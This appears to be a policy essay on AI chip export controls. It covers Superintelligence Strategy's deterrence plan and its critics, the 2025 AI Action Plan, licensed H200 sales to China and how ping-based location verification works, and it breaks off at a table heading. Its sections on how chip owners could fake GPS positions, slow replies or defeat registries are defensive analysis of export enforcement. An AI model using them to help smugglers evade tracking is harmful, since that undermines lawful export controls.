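The nuclear comparison may be more useful for designing an agreement than for describing chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and keep access to civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that made verifiable commitments to handle chips securely could buy large numbers of the best ones. Civilian uses, which mostly complicate export controls, would then give countries a reason to join.

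### Whom the tracking is meant to stop

Superintelligence Strategy says that compute security is meant to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and rogue states. Yet its worked example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that sends chips to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a rogue state.

Superintelligence Strategy may use China as its example simply because it is a realistic one, since American law already forbids unlicensed sales of these chips to China and the known smuggling goes there. Licences, cameras and location checks also work the same way whoever the illegal buyer is. Still, an enforcement system that mostly catches shipments to China in practice limits China's compute.

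In his commentary, Hendrycks distinguishes between keeping chips away from terrorists and keeping them away from powerful states. He says that keeping them from powerful states is "worth considering" but is not the plan's focus. Keeping them from terrorists, he argues, is in every powerful state's interest. The United States wants Russia to know where Russia's fissile material is, and by the same reasoning should want China to know where China's chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want China to track its own chips.

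The comparison with Russia is good, but it is about a country securing its own material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for better locks and inventories at Russian nuclear sites to prevent theft. It did not expect to get the material back. Beijing could likewise use a Chinese chip registry to locate the chips, but Washington would learn nothing from it unless Beijing chose to share it.

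If someone smuggles a thousand H100s from Singapore to a data centre in Shenzhen, the shipment is a failure for BIS, since China has gained compute and the American lead has shrunk. But if the Chinese government then registers the chips and guards them well, terrorists can't get them. The chips might not even count as missing under the measure in the plan's appendix, which is the number of chips whose location is unknown. Intercepting the chips in transit would serve both the aim of preserving the American lead and the aim of keeping chips from terrorists, but once China has secured them, only the first aim is unmet.

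A commenter on Hendrycks's post objected to the emphasis on terrorists for another reason, writing that a terrorist group would not be the first to build superintelligence while American companies were spending billions on it, and that the danger seemed chosen to appeal to security officials. This is unfair, because Superintelligence Strategy is concerned with terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and neither requires superintelligence. But the commenter is right that the paper's compute security measures do not address the most powerful systems, which it leaves to deterrence.

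### A plan that rejects monopoly and moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. One is to leave AI developers alone. Another is a moratorium, which they think would fail because governments can't verify it and each would be tempted to break it. The third is monopoly, in which one country tries to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the rest. They call their own approach the "Multipolar Strategy".

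Superintelligence Strategy argues against plans for an American AI monopoly, such as Aschenbrenner's government project. It predicts that rivals would easily find and sabotage the data centres of an American "AI Manhattan Project". It adds that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and that securing the project against spies would slow it down. Its summary states that "a race for AI-enabled dominance endangers all states".

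It is therefore odd to class *Superintelligence Strategy* as a plan for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja even suggest that a lead can endanger the country that has it. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, a growing American lead could make war more likely, at least if the leading projects were also secure against disruption and theft.

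One commenter asked Hendrycks whether the United States should then allow China to buy the newest chips, to keep the two sides in balance. The plan doesn't require this. Deterrence depends on China being able to sabotage an American project, which it could do with far fewer chips than the United States has. But if Chinese leaders concluded that sabotage would no longer work, a wide gap in compute would give them more to fear. "Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't specify how large a gap would be acceptable.

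The competitiveness part of the plan does favour the United States, since domestic chip factories would secure its own supply. The plan's advocates in Washington went further. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, submitted recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which it summarises in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*. It asked for mandatory location verification and a licensing and notification regime for export-controlled chips, and suggested that the government's AI Safety Institute might work on export enforcement. It again named rogue actors as the target, but also spoke of maintaining "our edge in the AI race". In a separate statement, the Action Fund promoted the plan as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership".

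Some of this is presumably salesmanship, because an administration that wanted to win the race was unlikely to adopt a plan that meant not trying to. But it shows how easily the tracking proposals can be separated from the rest. An official who thinks MAIM is absurd can still use the licences and location checks to stay ahead.

The plan is also not a capability cap, at least in its milder form. Superintelligence Strategy concludes that its measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". It does single out one activity to deter, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. The threat applies to American companies as much as to Chinese ones, since China would be threatening the American ones. Under MAIM, the United States would hold back because it feared what China might do, rather than because it had accepted a rule, as it would under a cap.

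### Objections and the authors' replies

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that nonproliferation of chips has broad support, though it is more controversial than competitiveness. He calls it an ordinary and obviously wise policy, similar to the restrictions governments place on many other goods. He seems impatient that the United States had not added location reporting to chip firmware, which he thought it could presumably do. He is far more doubtful about MAIM. Training now takes place in large, obvious data centres, he writes, but a country willing to give up some efficiency could spread it out.

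Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hiding or hardening a project would be expensive, would slow it down, and would show rivals that the country meant to bid for dominance. This is plausible for a hardened data centre, which satellites can see, but less convincing for chips dispersed among ordinary commercial sites, where a rival may see nothing unusual. A good chip registry would help there, provided somebody outside the country could check it.

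Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects to the aim of nonproliferation itself. She argues that governments should instead use "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads to everyone else. They could spend that time on defences such as better disease surveillance or more secure software. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. The falling cost of compute supports her argument, because control over large clusters will not keep an ability out of reach once a small cluster is enough.

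Hendrycks's commentary partly answers this by arguing that terrorists cannot be deterred, so someone has to deny them the means. That explains why denial would be valuable but not how long it could last. The two positions are closer than Toner's title implies, since tracking that delayed the spread of an ability by two years would also lengthen the buffer. The positions differ on whether the delay is worth permanent supervision of an ordinary commercial product.

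In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND concentrate on the risk of war. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might attack too early because it had misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that location verification and data-centre inspections would reduce it. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but errors in intelligence become more harmful under a doctrine of acting on it. Knowing where a rival's chips are is also little help in judging how close the rival is to superintelligence.

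Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would restrain themselves unless each could detect and punish cheating. They describe verification as "scaffolding" for agreements that governments could later enforce.

They also call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical" and say that critics make too much of it. That reply concerns the parallel between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. It doesn't cover the comparison between chips and uranium, from which "Superintelligence Strategy" takes practical methods such as cameras and inventories.

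The criticism with the largest consequences for tracking comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a rival could not reliably see an intelligence recursion begin. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when the recursion starts, and the last steps might be too fast for anyone to respond. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

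Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the point about speed to David Abecassis and reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. In response to the objection that the argument is circular, they suggest that deterrence can start with the espionage governments already conduct and add inspections later. That seems a fair answer for the early stages, but it doesn't solve the problem of a gradual takeover of research. They argue, however, that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it has for cyberattacks on the American power grid.

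MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to observe than what an AI system is doing, and chip tracking could reveal a forbidden cluster before anyone trained a model on it. MIRI accepts that this would temporarily prevent any development of advanced AI and delay some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja do not adopt the proposal, but they say the same transparency measures could help states commit to earlier lines if a line at recursion proved too late.

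## The AI Action Plan and location checks as export enforcement

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after *Superintelligence Strategy*. Both documents recommend location checks, but the plan leaves out the deterrence that the paper combined them with. The plan followed a January executive order in which President Trump promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". National Law Review calls it an advisory document. It recommends actions to federal agencies, but does not bind chip sellers or data centres until an agency turns a recommendation into a rule.

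### Two recommendations on enforcement

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA (2025), has a short section on enforcing export controls on AI compute. The section starts from the premise that denying compute to foreign adversaries is a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security, and makes two recommendations.

Under the first, the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council would work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. Location verification means checking that a chip is in the country or at the site where it should be. The plan needs only the country, since its stated purpose is to make sure that chips are not in "countries of concern". Suppose a company moves 2,000 chips from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta without recording the move.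 That would violate the licence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, but the Action Plan's check would not flag it, because neither city is in a country of concern. The check only has to be precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, which makes it easier to build and less intrusive for the owner.

The second recommendation is for Commerce to start a new enforcement effort with intelligence officials, who would help it follow developments in AI hardware and try to identify every country or region through which chips are being diverted. Commerce could then carry out more end-use checks where the risk is high, especially in countries without a BIS export control officer, who is posted abroad and whose work includes inspecting exported goods. The two recommendations would work well together because BIS could combine location data with intelligence to decide where to send inspectors first,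 such as a country already under suspicion where 500 chips had stopped responding to location checks.

The plan proposes only to "explore" location checks, whereas its biosecurity section would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders and customers. That section also calls for enforcement mechanisms rather than reliance on voluntary promises. The chip section contains no requirement, deadline or technical standard. It doesn't specify who would receive the location data or what would happen to an owner whose chips stopped reporting their location. Defense One (2025) nevertheless reported that the plan "imposes tracking requirements for advanced chips".

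The caution may have been sensible, because a mandate would have forced the Commerce Department to choose a method before anyone had used one on millions of chips in facilities owned by others. But the department could easily ignore an instruction to explore location checks.

Nothing in the plan limits American AI. Its first part calls for removing rules to leave the private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Agencies are to revise or repeal regulations that unnecessarily hinder AI, and federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI laws. The government would test the most powerful models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but the plan sets no consequence for a bad result. Tracking is meant to keep chips from rivals, a simpler purpose than in any of the plans discussed so far, and laboratories in the United States would have nothing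 to report.

The plan also directs agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This intelligence could provide the estimate of China's progress that Aschenbrenner's strategy lacked.

### Wide exports without a ceiling

The administration also wants to sell far more American AI abroad. Under the plan, Commerce would collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. Any country willing to join an American AI alliance could buy the packages. The White House argues that countries that can't get American technology will come to depend on America's rivals instead.

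More exports put more chips within reach of smugglers. The Biden administration had responded by limiting exports. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes its AI Diffusion Framework, issued in its last days in office in January 2025, which created worldwide licensing requirements and the first controls on the weights of closed models. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused licenses. Most other countries each had a ceiling of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its ceiling by signing an agreement with Washington, approved data-centre companies could get separate allocations, and small orders didn't count toward the ceiling.

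This capped exports but not capability, since American companies could still build whatever they liked at home. It also limited smuggling, crudely but dependably. If a country can import only 50,000 chips, smugglers there can divert at most 50,000. If it can import 500,000, they can send China the same number by diverting a tenth of them.

Suppose smugglers divert 5 percent of the chips that arrive. China gets 2,500 chips with the ceiling and 25,000 without it. To sell ten times as many chips without more reaching China, the United States has to cut the diversion rate to 0.5 percent. The Action Plan offers tracking and inspections as the means of doing that. A ceiling restricts honest and dishonest buyers in Malaysia equally, but with tracking, BIS could let honest buyers have as many chips as they wanted and cut off companies whose chips were found to be missing.

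But a ceiling holds even when officials don't know where the chips are. Tracking fails if smugglers can defeat the check, or if the check works and nobody acts on it. Tracking also can't serve every purpose of the Diffusion Framework. The ceilings would have kept most of the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, as Aschenbrenner wanted, whereas a five-gigawatt site in the Gulf would pass a location check as long as the chips stayed there.

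BIS announced in May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, chip companies and partner governments had protested against the framework. BIS promised a replacement but never fully described it. The old text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on 19 November 2026, along with the controls on model weights. For most of that time, a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand faced no ceiling on quantity, no compulsory location check and usually no licence requirement.

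The plan also presses allies to copy American controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American companies may not. If persuasion fails, the White House threatens tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Tracking contributes little here, because a location check on an Nvidia chip cannot detect a Dutch company selling a Shanghai factory the chipmaking equipment that Huawei's suppliers need. The plan therefore also recommends new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

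### Trackers, budgets and rules since July 2025

Three weeks after the plan came out, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China. Some devices were in the packaging of servers and others were inside the servers themselves. Investigators have used such devices for decades, for example to follow aircraft parts, and had begun using them with AI chips before the plan.

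A hidden tracker has its own battery, so it can report its location from a crate on a dock in Hong Kong, where the chips themselves could not. It can also give prosecutors a record of the shipment's route and stops. But investigators must pick the right shipment beforehand and get access to it, and smugglers can search the boxes. Court papers in one American prosecution included a message warning an associate to look carefully for a tracker. The method suits building a case against a particular reseller, but BIS can't use it to find out how many of the chips sold to Malaysia last year are still there.

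Finding that out takes inspectors, and BIS has few. In 2025 a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS had a budget of $191 million that year to license and enforce controls on chips and many other goods. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $450 million, more than twice as much. Congress may not approve the request, and new officers would need training and a host government willing to let them inspect. Still, the request is probably the most concrete step the administration has taken towards the second recommendation, since BIS can't do more end-use checks without more people.

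Commerce has done less about the first recommendation. BIS has issued two large rules on AI chips since the plan, but by early December 2026 it had not made location verification a general condition of exporting the chips. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales confirm how powerful the chips are but not where they go, and they may cover only a sample of each batch. Buyers must describe their physical security, and BIS reserves the right to use "any methods it deems appropriate" to check what applicants certify. Those methods could include location checks, though BIS doesn't mention them.

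The November 2026 rule likewise depends on licences and on companies investigating their customers. The summary of the rule does not mention location verification. The rule does fit other parts of the Action Plan. In the five countries where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion, American-owned companies can still receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction, so American cloud providers can keep expanding there. Commerce also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system, which gives foreign governments a reason to look for smuggled chips themselves.

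It is hard to credit the plan with the November rule, however. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. BIS did not even write the rule. According to its own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council did. ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal rules now use for AI, under an executive order.)

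The closest thing to a location requirement has come from Nvidia. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, use its software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia announced this two days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate. Nvidia could presumably drop this condition on its customers, whereas the pending Chip Security Act would create a legal duty.

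This could be what the plan meant by exploring location checks "in collaboration with industry". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former official now at the council, says the Huang hearings showed the risks of outsourcing export enforcement to private companies. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, who were not bound by the list.

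McGuire also points out that American controls don't stop a Chinese company from buying AI chips inside the United States. The American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under American sanctions, could therefore buy them without a licence, and it had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. A location check would not flag such chips while they remained in the United States, where they are allowed to be.

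### From the H20 to the H200

While officials were working out how to keep chips from China, the administration also decided to allow some sales there. In April 2025 it required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In mid-July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. About a week later, the Action Plan called for denying adversaries access to advanced compute. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales to China, and Beijing began to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chips.

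The H200 was a much bigger concession, since it has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance by the measure BIS uses for its thresholds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the decision to Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. Trump said afterward that they had discussed chips, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

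American approval for H200 sales proved easier to get than Chinese approval. Washington licensed ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences arrived in August. The American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

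Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The January rule remains in force, so BIS can still approve new sales.

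A 25 percent charge on $2.4 billion would come to about $600 million, more than the administration requested to run BIS for a year. The charge is collected as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, so the actual sum depends on their declared value.

### The case for selling and the case against

BIS gives little of the argument for these sales in its January rule. It asserts that the change is necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, then devotes most of the rule to conditions meant to keep the sales from doing harm. For instance, an exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer for chips and that production for China won't take up factory capacity needed for American orders.

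Officials and Nvidia have argued elsewhere for selling some chips to China. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them hooked on American technology, while holding back its best chips. Developers write software for the chips they have, they argue, so if Nvidia leaves the market, developers will write it for Huawei's chips, and Huawei will earn the money and gain the experience to improve them. Huawei could later offer a complete Chinese alternative to the countries that the Action Plan wants to supply. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia stood to earn billions from the policy, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

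Critics reply that compute is what Chinese laboratories lack, so selling it to them directly narrows the American lead in return for a commercial benefit that may never come. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticized the sales more harshly at the December hearing, accusing Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asking why the government let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

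Some objections concern how BIS applied the rule. BIS promised case-by-case review, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. If so, staff may have given too little scrutiny to the conditions, many of which rely on the applicant's own certification.

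The volume limit is also looser than it looks. China may receive half as many units of a product as American customers have received, so if they have received a million H200s, China may have 500,000. The limit doesn't count the chips China already has, makes or smuggles in. It keeps America ahead two to one in H200s, but the lead in total compute also depends on the other chips each country has.

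Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence so far, and it counts against the administration's argument more than against the critics'. Chinese developers will stay dependent on American chips only if their government allows it. But Beijing let in only small batches for companies that were short of compute and held back the rest, apparently to leave room for Huawei. It could benefit from the sales without becoming dependent on them. The critics have to explain why Beijing left several hundred thousand H200s in storage. Perhaps Beijing cares more about making its own chips than about the next year of AI progress, or expects its companies to use American chips abroad.

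### What legal sales do to location checks

Before December 2025, an H200 that a location check placed in Shenzhen was almost certainly smuggled. Now it may belong to Tencent, under a licence. The Action Plan's test, whether a chip is in a country of concern, therefore no longer separates legal chips from smuggled ones. Officials would have to match each chip's identity with a licence, which would require a chip registry that the plan doesn't mention. Legal chips also make smuggled ones easier to hide, since a thousand smuggled H200s could be installed in a data centre that already has 10,000 licensed ones.

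Licensed exports can also supply China with far more compute than smuggling does. BIS's approvals for China cover nearly three times as many chips as the smuggling allegations that Epoch AI added up, though the two figures don't count quite the same thing. Most of the approved chips may never have reached a Chinese data centre, but Beijing mainly stopped them, and it could change its mind.

The policy is easier to defend if it divides chips by generation, with the United States selling China limited numbers of older chips and using enforcement to keep back Blackwell and later generations. A location check would then be most valuable on the newest chips, and the simple test would work for them because none should be in China. This depends on a stable boundary between the chips China can buy and those it can't. The United States blocked H20 sales for three months in 2025, but by January 2026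 it allowed sales of the H200. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026, which would write the restriction on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months.

Congress is also asking what Commerce knew about the smuggling. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show whether officials had warned the company. The Senate Banking Committee wants to hear from Lutnick on 17 December, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that it has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come.

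## How location verification works and what it can detect

The AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to explore location checks but did not name a method. CSET's September 2026 assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, favours ping-based location verification backed up by physical inspections. Ping-based verification times a chip's reply to a trusted server. It can often show that a chip is not in China, but it can't show which rack the chip is in, and officials learn very little from a slow reply.

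### Why officials can't rely on GPS

A GPS receiver can usually find its own position to within 3 to 100 metres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Timing methods are accurate to somewhere between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. But GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Officials would also have to trust a position reported by equipment that the owner controls, and IAPS puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at as little as $200.

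Mobile networks can locate a phone from nearby towers, and a similar method could use Wi-Fi routers. IAPS considers these methods insecure too, and using them would typically require manufacturers to add an antenna to each chip.

Timing is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light. Even an owner who controls every machine in the building cannot get a message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back in five milliseconds.

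### From a reply to a distance

For example, an owner may declare that an H200 is at a data centre in Singapore. To check this, a landmark server (a trusted server at a known location) elsewhere in the city opens an encrypted connection to the chip, sends it a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the timer and checks that the signature matches that chip's key. The number is different every time, so the owner can't reuse an old reply.

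The server then converts the time into a distance. The formula in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on checking rented chips, is

r = ½ × ρ × κ × c

Here r is the greatest possible distance, ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light in a vacuum, and κ is the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels. The factor of one half accounts for the signal travelling out and back.

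In optical fibre κ is about two-thirds, so light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most ½ × 5 × 200 = 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 750 kilometres.

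Finally, an official or a program compares the result with the declared location. Singapore is inside the 500-kilometre circle, so the chip passes. Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also inside the circle, so the check doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore. It does rule out China, which is enough for the Action Plan's aim of ensuring that chips are not in countries of concern.

The circle is always larger than it needs to be, because the chip takes time to sign the number, equipment along the route holds data briefly, and cables don't run in straight lines. The server counts all of this delay as travel time, so each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius. These errors can only make a chip look further away than it is.

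A second landmark server can narrow the area. If one in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of that city and 500 kilometres of Singapore, so it must be where the two circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that calculates the chip's most likely position from all the delays. An owner can dispute this estimate more easily than the circles, because it depends on how fast the networks normally are, while the circles depend only on physics.

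One nearby server helps more than many distant ones. In tests of rented chips, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a limit of 79 kilometres for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in a region with many landmarks. The limit was 298 kilometres for an older V100, whose nearest landmark was further away. CSET expects an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). For that accuracy, the server would need a reply in about a third of a millisecond.

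How precisely a chip must be located depends on its distance from China. In Singapore, the 5-millisecond reply leaves a margin of about 2,000 kilometres, but Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply within about 1 millisecond to prove that it was not in China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmark servers near the countries where diversion is most likely.

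What a location check needs to detect depends on its purpose. A government preserving a lead mainly needs to know which country a chip is in, while inspectors enforcing a capability cap would want to know how many chips were working together. IAPS suggests that location checks could reveal a large group of chips active in one region, which might be training a model. But a check accurate to 20 miles can't distinguish 50,000 chips in one data centre from 50,000 spread over several neighbouring ones.

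### Why a slow reply proves little

If the same chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply, the circle has a radius of 4,000 kilometres and includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. The chip may be in China, but the data may also have taken a roundabout route, or the owner may have slowed the reply on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* calls timing "one-sided evidence" because an owner can add delay but can't reduce the time that light needs to travel. Timing can therefore clear a chip of suspicion when the reply is fast, but it can't prove that a chip was smuggled.

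The method is therefore most useful if the owner has to supply the proof. CNAS (2025) similarly described location verification as a feature that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. A chip in Singapore should be able to reply quickly to a server in the same city, and the owner can try again if the network was busy. If the replies are still slow after a month, officials have a reason to visit. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that a delay so long that the chip could be anywhere on Earth could itself be a warning sign.

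Officials can also look for changes in a chip's response time. If a chip has responded in 4 milliseconds for a year and suddenly takes 30, someone may have moved it, although IAPS cautions that the data centre may just have changed its internet connection. Officials would probably do better to watch groups of chips, such as all those sold to one buyer or shipped by one company. If 1 percent of a million chips stop responding in a given week for ordinary reasons, officials have 10,000 chips to check and no obvious place to start. If 900 of those chips came from the same reseller, they could start with that reseller.

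### How the server knows which chip replied

The timing limits where a reply came from, but officials also need to know which chip sent it. They use attestation, in which the chip proves its identity cryptographically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a location check needs only reliable proof of identity from the chip. It doesn't require access to the owner's data or control over how the owner uses the chip.

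Advanced AI chips already contain the necessary keys, and engineers have built a working prototype on Nvidia's H100, which Avellar and Grunewald call "rudimentary". Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing its own version, which times communication with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The prototype is encouraging because the H100 went on sale in 2022, years before Nvidia announced any location software, so an update might be able to add the check to chips that customers already own. But a prototype can't show how well the method would work on a million chips, some of them owned by people with a strong reason to fool it.

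A correct reply shows where the chip is only if nobody has extracted the key from it. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is part of the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident that the key would be safe from an adversary with physical access. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. An error rate too low to show up in a small test could still lead to many misidentified chips among millions.

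*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a secure processor to each chip, which would protect the key better. The processor could also time the signals itself and report only that the chip was in a permitted area, so nobody else would learn even its rough position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification to such a processor would take less than a year.

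According to the same paper, a secure enough processor might make location checks unnecessary for an international agreement, since governments could trust the chip to enforce the rules wherever it was. That would work for a cap on AI capabilities but would not help a government trying to stay ahead of China, because any working chip that reaches China adds to China's compute, even if it enforces limits on training runs.

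### What a chip registry adds

A landmark server in Singapore can confirm that a chip is nearby, but officials need a record such as a chip registry to know whether the chip is supposed to be there. IAPS describes a similar system for mobile phones, in which the network checks a phone's unique number against a list of stolen handsets and blocks any phone on it.

The registry also makes cheating harder, because an owner has to make a chip appear to be at a particular address rather than just somewhere outside China, and a landmark server near that address can test the claim. IAPS thinks this would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries. Avellar and Grunewald add that officials could use the registry to find reports that contradict each other, such as replies from the same serial number in Bangkok and Jakarta within an hour.

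A registry is useful only while it is up to date. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require notification whenever someone exports a controlled AI chip, re-exports it or transfers ownership. Avellar and Grunewald would like the registry to cover re-exports too but doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. Chips already sold would also be missing from the registry until their owners added them.

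CSET proposes putting one body in charge of knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however many times the chip is resold. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise each new owner would have to take over the duty to report, and smugglers would be the least likely to do so.

### What the checks would cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher estimate in their 2026 IAPS paper. They put firmware development at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for a total of about $13 million to $63 million over five years.

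Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 paper as their source, so the two figures are not independent. The lower figure may be for a narrower system, since checking that chips are outside a few restricted countries takes fewer servers than locating them anywhere in the world. AI Frontiers reports that locating chips worldwide would take fewer than 500 servers. With 500, the annual cost range works out to $5,000 to $25,000 per server, which sounds reasonable for rented machines.

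CSET is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Even the top of the 2026 range, $12.5 million, is small compared with what it would protect. That amount would have bought 500 to 625 H100s at 2024 prices, and it is less than 7 percent of BIS's 2025 budget. But the IAPS estimates are for firmware and servers, and an alert is of little use unless BIS can also pay someone to investigate it.

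CSET also compared ping checks with inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. The result depends on the team's assumptions about how often smugglers would defeat each method, and nobody has good data on that. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine ping checks with a small number of inspections.

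### Paperwork, visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate ping checks and the other ways of locating a chip. The table gives their ratings for intrusiveness and strength and summarizes what they write about cost.

| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | Strength |
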